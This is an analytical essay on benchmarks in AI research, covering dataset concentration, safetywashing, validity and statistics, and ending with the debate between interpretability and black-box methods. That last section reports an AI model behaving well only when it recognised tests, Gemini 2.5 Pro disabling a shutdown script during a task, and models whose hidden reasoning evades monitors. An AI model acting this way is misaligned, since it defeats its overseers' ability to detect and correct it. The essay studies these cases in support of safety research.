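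The timing also suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field, which stayed varied for about 25 years after benchmarking arrived in the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson offer two reasons. First, reviewers and theorists still cared about things other than benchmark scores, and papers often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Second, computers were too weak for any one approach to do much better than the others.

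Then graphics chips and large datasets allowed neural networks to grow. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 10,000 in a very similar network from 1989. Research on this scale suited companies with a lot of data and computers. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. So even in Koch and Peterson's own account, benchmarks were only one of several reasons AI research narrowed.

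A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, is more specific about what benchmarks contributed. It describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, the strength of large neural networks. Because these networks are hard to understand, reviewers found it harder to judge them in other ways, so the field relied on benchmarks even more.

### A few datasets from a few places

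Whoever supplies the data for a benchmark has some control over what other researchers try to be good at. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this with Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. They looked at 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, and for each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. If a task has n datasets and researchers have used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, then

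G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and researchers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360 and the divisor is 2 × 4 × 100, or 800, so G is 0.45. The correction raises it to 0.60, the median for a task in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

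In the median task, 58% of dataset use also involved data made for a different task. Only about 7% of papers on image generation tested their systems on datasets designed for it. Twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all uses across the catalogue.

This is concentration of data, not methods. Organisers of common tasks want groups to try different methods on the same data, but if a hundred groups tried a hundred different methods on the same recordings, the Gini coefficient would be 1. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy and that few institutions can afford to build large datasets. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch said that the study could not show whether the feared harms, such as a distorted picture of progress, were happening.

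The rise in concentration was smaller for language tasks, and in some versions of the calculation it disappeared. Language researchers also created new datasets more often. Their field has used common tasks for longer than most, so this counts against the simple claim that common tasks narrow research. One reason for the difference may be that contests such as WMT's bring in new data every year.

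More recently, companies seem to have had the opposite problem, using too many different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found that the developers had highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63% of which were used by only one developer. A company that can choose its own benchmarks can nearly always find one on which it leads, so this variety makes systems harder to compare.

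### Fewer quarrels, and their price

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary in the journal *Digital Society*, suggests that benchmarks serve largely to limit conflict between researchers. Once a community accepts a benchmark, people with incompatible theories can work together and set those theories aside. Campolo draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who found that engineers in the US Army adopted cost-benefit analysis only when political pressure had put their judgement in doubt. Speech researchers were in a similar position after Pierce's letter. Campolo offers this account as a hypothesis and adds no new data. If it is right, a lack of open dispute in a field is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The hypothesis leaves open why a community chose a particular benchmark, and the scores can't explain that either.

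Another concern is that ideas which lose today may be needed later, so someone has to keep them alive until then. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a leading machine learning conference, compares this to exaptation, the biological term for a trait that takes on a new use. Bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for instance, became part of the ear. In computing, the mathematical core of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. A network design called LSTM attracted few citations for years after 1997, while most of the field preferred other methods, but it later powered voice assistants.

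All these ideas survived, however, so they can't show that benchmarks eliminate good ones. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the ideas that were lost, but reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to pay for. They propose fairly modest changes, such as having a conference accept some papers for novelty and others for their scores, or draw lots among submissions of nearly equal quality.

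They also argue that benchmarks are less suited to alignment than to ordinary AI research. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who asks, but people have to work out together what "aligned", "safe" or "interpretable" should mean. This contrast is a little too sharp, because some questions about alignment also have answers that don't depend on who asks. One is whether an AI system told its user the truth about which files it had deleted, though there may be no such answer to whether it should have refused to delete them.

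### The case that deep learning was simply better

AI researchers may have abandoned other methods because deep learning worked better, rather than because benchmarks steered them away, much as most photographers stopped using film once digital cameras were good enough. AlexNet had a large lead in 2012, and deep networks also brought a large improvement in speech recognition on recorded telephone calls. Progress since then has been so fast that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts the main ethical objections to benchmarks but still calls it undeniable that they have driven progress.

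Koch and Peterson agree that the field advanced quickly, and they present its speed as a challenge to the belief that science needs undirected research. They object to what the field gave up for that speed, since large neural networks use a great deal of electricity and data and are very hard to explain. Deep learning may well have been the best method for accuracy without being the best for a field that also valued explanations. Interpretability researchers are now trying to explain these networks after they have been trained.

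Interviews and publication counts can't separate the effect of benchmarks from other causes of the narrowing. Interviewees have a motive to blame the test if their method lost and to praise it if their method won. Publication counts show when research narrowed, but better chips, larger datasets and corporate money arrived at about the same time. A more informative study would compare two similar fields, one of which adopted benchmarks ten years before the other, to see which narrowed first. Koch and Peterson studied a single field, so they could not make this comparison.

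Some of the disagreement may also be about different uses of the same score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that defenders value a benchmark as a compass, for checking whether a change was an improvement, while critics object to its use as a certificate that a system can do what its makers claim. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show whether a diet is working, but it could mislead a boxer about whether he is under his weight limit.

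### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The difference matters for AI safety because a company can present a high score on a safety benchmark as a certificate that its model is safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), from the Center for AI Safety (an American non-profit) and several universities, investigated whether such scores mostly reflect a model's general capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

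They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that separates the models most. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results, was each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones.

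The table shows some of the results. Higher scores always mean a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
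| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three safety benchmarks ranked the models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could probably raise its score on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

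The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A second model that is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of about 0.09 because it is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

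Explaining what a benchmark is for doesn't always prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Its creators meant the unambiguous questions as an ordinary comprehension test for comparison, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited results on these questions as evidence of safety.

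A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety, because the companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety work. The lower correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value from about −10% to 60%.

Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. A company can't improve its score on the weapons benchmark by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing. But the score still tracks capability very closely, because the benchmark is a knowledge test that gives higher scores to models that know less.

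The results cover chat models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating such checks as training methods change. They also concluded that measurement should replace the verbal arguments that had guided much alignment research. Two years later, Lotfi and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from a similar worry, fearing that researchers will settle on safety metrics before they understand what they need to measure. The table partly supports both views. Researchers needed data to discover that the ETHICS benchmark ranks models much as a capability test does, but correlations can't show what a test of ethics ought to contain.

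Researchers comparing safety methods can avoid much of the problem by applying every method to the same model, so that differences in general ability between models can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this voluntarily, because people drift away from such norms when a benchmark becomes popular. The organiser of a common task can require all entrants to use the same model.

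## When a shared score can decide between research agendas

A rule that every entrant must work on the same model makes a contest fairer, but people still have to decide what follows from the result. Suppose an organiser plants 20 faults in a model. A team that reads the model's activations finds 14 of them, and a team that only asks the model questions finds 11. Anyone who concludes that reading activations deserves most of the field's money has assumed four things:

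1. Both camps accept the task as a fair version of their own goal.
2. The metric tracks that goal.
3. The gap is larger than luck would produce, and it would survive on a fresh test.
4. The approach that does better now will also do better in the long run.

The score supports the conclusion only if all four are true. If someone is 80% sure of each and their doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

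### A task that both camps accept

A team that loses can say that the test was bad, and sometimes nobody can prove otherwise. Physicists searching for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, had this problem, and the sociologist Harry Collins has followed their field since 1972. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he was detecting about seven waves a day with a large aluminium bar. Many physicists thought this number was far too high, because a universe that produced so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other groups built detectors and found no waves. But according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, Weber found fault with all six experiments, and his critics found fault with five of them.

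Collins calls the difficulty the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether waves this strong reach the Earth, but to know whether a detector is good, they need to check that it gives the right answer, which is what they disagree about. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) argues that repeating an experiment therefore can't settle such a dispute on its own. The physicists he interviewed also judged one another's results by reputation, university and even nationality.

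One way out is to calibrate the detector by feeding it a signal of known strength. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their bars and persuaded Weber to do the same, and their detectors seemed to be at least as sensitive as his. But one researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is unlike a wave that acts on the whole bar. Collins thinks calibration ends an argument only when people agree to stop questioning the substitute signal. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) explains that Allan Franklin, who writes on the history of physics, defends calibration as a reasonable way to check results independently of their interpretation. Franklin also considers the gravitational wave dispute atypical of physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*.

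Both views apply to common tasks. In speech recognition, few people doubted that a careful transcript was the right answer, so the regress hardly arose. An organiser who plants faults in a model calibrates the teams with a substitute signal, and the losing teams can object that natural faults look different. Keeping the faults secret doesn't remove this objection. The managers of later gravitational wave detectors twice inserted fake signals without telling the analysts, and Collins found that the analysts still had to agree among themselves on what the data meant.

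A camp may also complain that the organiser set the wrong task. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) separate disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure performance on it. They asked 46 people who work on language technology, most of them academic researchers, to rate eight tasks from 1 to 6. Respondents rated machine translation as fairly well defined but with poor metrics. They rated sentiment analysis (working out the feeling a text expresses) as less clearly defined, and their ratings of its clarity ranged from 2 to 6.

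An organiser can answer the translators' complaint by finding a better metric, but that wouldn't help two groups who mean different things by "sentiment", because each would want a metric for its own meaning. They need separate tasks unless one group accepts the other's definition.

Researchers can also accept a task out of habit. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a popular test in which the answer to each question appears in a supplied passage, changed what many researchers meant by question answering, from finding information anywhere to reading comprehension. Rivals agreeing to a task before they start is therefore stronger evidence that it is fair than a field accepting it after ten years of working on it.

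Alignment researchers are likely to have trouble here. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, such as those of "harmlessness", were often contested.

### What the metric rewards

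Even when both camps accept the task, a good score does not by itself show progress toward the goal. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, spells out the steps between the two that researchers usually leave unstated: the data must represent the task, the task must require a certain ability, and that ability must be part of what the field wants to understand. If a program can answer questions about photographs without seeing the photographs, for instance, its score is not evidence of vision.

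Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Two of their checks use correlations. A new anxiety test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those of other good anxiety tests, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on a test of something else, such as vocabulary.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, and grouped the rest by what their creators said they measured. Tests of general abilities mostly ranked the models similarly, even when one was supposed to measure knowledge and another reasoning. Safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked them differently.

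Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests in which models wrote out their answers. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, also followed reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or may just reason badly.

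A weak correlation doesn't prove that either test is bad. Doctors score a newborn's health by adding up five signs that need not go together, and Desai and colleagues accept that safety may be similar. They did find that their benchmarks clearly separated two safety subjects. Models that were good at refusing dangerous requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. An organiser who scored refusal alone would therefore reward a model for refusing almost everything.

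An inaccurate metric can still rank two camps correctly if it is wrong by about the same amount for both. BLEU was a fair guide for comparing similar translation systems but a poor one for comparing different kinds of systems, which rival agendas usually produce. So an organiser should look for errors that affect one camp more than the other. For example, a contest that gives full marks for describing a fault in words and none for locating it in the weights would ignore part of what an interpretability team can do.

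Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, also means that a metric which was adequate at first can become worse through use. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if nobody cheats. Divide each system's score into real quality, Q, and everything else that the metric happens to reward, E. If Q and E are unrelated and each follows a bell curve across the competitors, then the expected share of a high scorer's lead over the average that comes from real quality is

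variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of E).

Early in a field's history, systems differ a lot in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and E has one of 2, quality's share of the variance in scores is 36/40, or 90%. Ten years later, every serious team has adopted the best ideas, and quality has a standard deviation of only 1 point. Its share is now 1/5, or 20%, so the top system leads mostly because it happens to suit the metric. If some teams also tune their systems to the metric, E varies more and quality's share falls further.

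### Luck, and tests used too often

Now suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A scores 82% and B scores 80%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 140 |

The two systems were both right or both wrong on 900 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 100, of which A got 60 right and the other system got 40. If the systems were equally good, each of those 100 results would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. A is probably better, but a careful judge would want more questions.

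If each system had answered its own separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would have been

√(0.82 × 0.18/1000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1000) = 0.0175,

or 1.75 points, and luck would produce a gap of two points or more about a quarter of the time. Shared test data therefore makes a comparison more precise as well as fairer.

Small tests are much less informative. Suppose the two teams in the example about planted faults both found the same nine, the activation team found five more, and the other team found two more. The comparison then depends on the seven faults that only one team found, and seven flips of a fair coin would split 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. MMLU, by contrast, is a popular set of 14,042 exam questions. If A and B disagreed on a tenth of them, luck would be an unlikely explanation for a lead of about half a point. Researchers often skip this calculation.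 Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Comparing one system from each camp, however precisely, tells us only about those two systems. If five teams from one camp score 82, 71, 69, 66 and 62, and five from the other score 78, 76, 74, 73 and 69, the first camp has the winner but the second has the higher average, 74 against 70. The winner may have had a better method or just better programmers. To learn about the methods, an organiser needs several independent teams from each camp.

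Using a test repeatedly creates another problem. In the leaderboard example, the best of the 100 guessing programs scored around 54% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Their owner can beat that score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then letting all 100 vote on each question. The vote would get about 60% on this test, or about 69% with 400 programs, but it would still get 50% on new questions. The owner never saw the correct answers, but he learned a little about them from each score. Researchers do something similar, mostly without meaning to, when they try many small changes and keep those that raise the score. This is called overfitting to the test.

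Statisticians therefore advised researchers to lock test data away. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that machine learning researchers put it on the internet instead. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks. According to the argument about guessing programs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 should have become worthless.

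Model rankings on ImageNet have mostly held up on new data. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original recipe. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed nearly the same. Hardt's group built ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size and number of classes but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose its pictures from the web by their captions, with no human check, and then trained the well-known network designs on it from scratch. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and that each improved on its predecessors by about as much.

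Hardt thinks the field avoided trouble from its habits mostly by luck. One plausible reason is that overfitting inflated the scores of similar systems by similar amounts, so their ranking held, much as the ranking of search systems did when the assessors changed at TREC. If so, this is less reassuring for a contest between agendas. All the designs in the ImageNot experiment were neural networks for labelling images, and a different kind of method might have gained less from years of tuning on the same pictures.

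Language models have also made rankings less stable. They learn from huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more practice material for a test than another. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test. Another problem is that when organisers combine many tasks into one ranking, new entrants can reverse the order of two existing systems. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, and each system gets one point for every rival it beats on each task. A leads by 2 points to 1. Then two weak systems enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, so B now leads by 7 points to 6.

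### Young methods and old ones

Even a perfectly fair contest would measure only how well the methods work now. Bourlard and his colleagues complained that a new idea usually makes a speech recogniser worse at first, and philosophers of science have long asked how much time researchers should give such ideas.

Imre Lakatos described a research programme as having a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws predict, for example, astronomers keep the laws and look for another planet that might be pulling it off course. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* argues that this is reasonable as long as the changes keep producing new predictions and at least some of them come true. Lakatos called a programme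 that meets this standard progressive, and one that only explains away its failures degenerating.

One of his examples is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, which Prout's followers blamed on impure samples. In 1860 the chemist Stas, after careful measurements, declared that the idea had no foundation. Prout's side would have done badly in a contest that year to predict measured atomic weights. Fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest are close to 37, so the average is 35.5.

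Lakatos concluded that researchers should treat young programmes leniently, and that an experiment comes to look decisive only years later. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that a two-slit experiment had shown that light is a wave. Most physicists agreed only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and its rivals had failed to keep up. If Lakatos is right, one round of a common task could rarely decide between agendas, but a long series of rounds might.

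The weakness of this advice is that it sets no time limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a dilemma that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend put to Lakatos. If funders stop paying for degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they keep paying, it is unclear what use there is in calling a programme degenerating. Lakatos replied that philosophers could appraise programmes without telling anyone what to do about them, but a funder with one grant and two applicants still has to choose between them.

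Larry Laudan gave a more definite answer. He distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces the present debate to that distinction. A doctor who needs a speech recogniser this afternoon should accept the one with the lowest error rate, but a researcher choosing what to work on for the next ten years is deciding what to pursue. Laudan's rule for that choice is that it is rational to pursue the tradition whose theories are improving fastest at solving problems. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) states the rule this way before criticising it.

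A common task with yearly rounds suits this rule because it records rates of improvement as well as scores. A newcomer that loses the first rounds but cuts its errors three times as fast as its rival would deserve support at once. But early progress is often easy, and rates are harder to measure than scores. If each year's score has a standard error of 2 points, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about 2.8, which could make a real gain of 3 points hard to detect. A gain of 12 points over four years would be clear. Comparing scores across years works only if the tests are equally hard, so organisers who use new data each year should also run some old systems on it.

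The University of Turku's *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a field needs alternatives in case its best theory fails, so speed isn't the only reason to support a method.

People who buy AI systems can be stricter about low scores than research funders should be. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy and product development. They found that a low score could stop a company from using a model, but a high score didn't guarantee the model would be used. Rejecting a model for a low score is sensible for a buyer, who needs something that works now, but a funder who applied the same rule to research would reject most new methods in their first year.

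### Agreeing beforehand on what would count as failure

Competitors can enter a common task without saying what would prove them wrong. In an adversarial collaboration, a format that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, rivals begin by designing an experiment together and writing down, before anyone collects data, which results would count against each of them. Ideally, neutral researchers then run the experiment.

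The best-known recent example concerns consciousness, where no one has a set of correct answers to score against. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and the theory's supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important part in this. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions with the Cogitate Consortium, which tested them and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

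The consortium showed pictures to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Some predictions of each theory were correct, but the consortium did not find the lasting synchronisation, and the second burst was mostly missing.

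Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of workspace theory can reply that people may not consciously notice when a dull picture disappears, and supporters of the other theory can doubt that the recordings were good enough to detect the synchronisation. Lakatos would have expected replies like these, because the failed predictions depended on assumptions in the protective belt.

The public quarrel began in 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results but before the *Nature* paper came out, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiment had tested predictions with no logical connection to the theory's central ideas, and that news reports had wrongly treated the theory as a leading one. Other researchers, including some who did not hold the theory, thought the label was unfair. The agreement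 about what would count as a test did not bind researchers who had not taken part in making it.

Still, the collaboration's written predictions showed where each theory went wrong, and the theories' supporters can't later deny having made them. A contest score would have shown only which theory predicted brain activity better overall. But testing two theories this way took years, whereas a common task can compare dozens of systems in one round. This kind of collaboration also requires theories precise enough to make predictions, and many research agendas consist mainly of a method that researchers hope will work.

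An organiser could combine the two formats by asking each camp, before a common task begins, to write down a result that would make it change its plans. An interpretability group might agree to stop using its tools to search for planted faults if black-box teams found as many at half the cost in three consecutive rounds. If neither camp can name such a result, the organiser will know before paying for the contest that it is unlikely to settle their dispute.

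## What interpretability and black-box researchers disagree about

To get two camps to name a result that would change their plans, an organiser has to know what they disagree about. For interpretability and black-box methods, the evidence comes from researchers' published essays, which show who believes what and why. The essays are weak evidence about which tools work better, because most of the writers build or fund one of the tools they are judging.

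### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can't rule out by testing a model's behaviour that training has given it a tendency to deceive, because a deceitful model may behave honestly in the test. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants a tool like an MRI scan that would have a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he was willing to bet that a true "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

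The scan would depend on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computation part by part. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations, a, as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

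a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each direction d is a candidate concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. For any one input nearly all the f's are zero, so a researcher can look at the few nonzero ones and try to name their concepts. Anthropic found over 30 million such concepts in one of its Claude models. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in its model.

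Auditors have a separate reason to want a model's weights. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that the weights let auditors search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, and train it further to bring out abilities that normally don't show. Neither technique explains how the model works, so an auditor can accept this argument and still doubt Amodei's.

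A good practical example came later in 2025, when Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour at all in a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded. The team compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to get a direction, v, associated with being tested. It then subtracted some of that direction while the model worked:

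a′ = a − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Researchers call this steering. The steered model misbehaved about 8% of the time. That figure needs some caution, because altering activations can also disturb a model in ways that have nothing to do with tests, but black-box testing had given 0%.

### The case against relying on it

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei a month after his essay with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard a large model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If something that short could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much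 smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

This is a good argument against hoping for a complete explanation, but a weaker one against looking for a particular fault. A mechanic can trace a rattle to a loose exhaust without understanding the whole car, and Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a very incomplete understanding of it.

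Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers filled some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", a judgment that is harder to defend since the work on Sonnet 4.5.

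But Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend a white-box method, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop this method, which is closely related to steering. If white-box teams beat black-box teams in a contest, the result could support Hendrycks's position as much as Amodei's, so an organiser would need to score mechanistic methods separately from simpler ways of using activations.

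Neel Nanda's doubts were more surprising because he leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he did not expect current lines of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. One difficulty is that a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He would still invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence, alongside black-box tests such as honeypots, which try to trick a model into revealing its intentions. He thinks people who see interpretability as the only reliable way to detect deception often demand a rigour from black-box methods that neither approach can offer.

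An older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further and argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

### How positions have moved

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had mostly tried to reduce the approximation error, which is the gap between the two sides of the ≈ sign above. The team found it hard to tell what a smaller error was worth. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as one involving probes. A probe is a simple detector that researchers train on labelled examples. It computes

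score = w · a + b

from the activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The team had predicted that probes built on an autoencoder's few active directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. Google DeepMind reports that the team then cut back its work on autoencoders, and that it would have struggled to reach this decision with any confidence without such tasks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, about becoming "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

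Scores have already settled a smaller dispute in this field, at least within one team. The researchers who had backed autoencoders ran the comparison, accepted the result and changed their work.

By late 2025 the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now measures progress on what it calls proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model, and it tries the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a set of maths problems to finish, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and the reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the team changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

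A proxy task is similar to a common task, but a team that chooses its own task and scores itself has no neutral organiser and no rivals. Google DeepMind recognises the risk of Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would do very well on some tests but fail on models that lie more subtly.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move away from fully explaining networks, towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a fear that black-box monitoring will get worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors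 based on tools that translate activations into text. But in early December 2026, a few weeks before Amodei's target year, the team did not think such tools were reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Both companies have therefore given up full explanation as their main aim, but they disagree somewhat about how to proceed. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end of a project, but is wary of using them to guide the research earlier.

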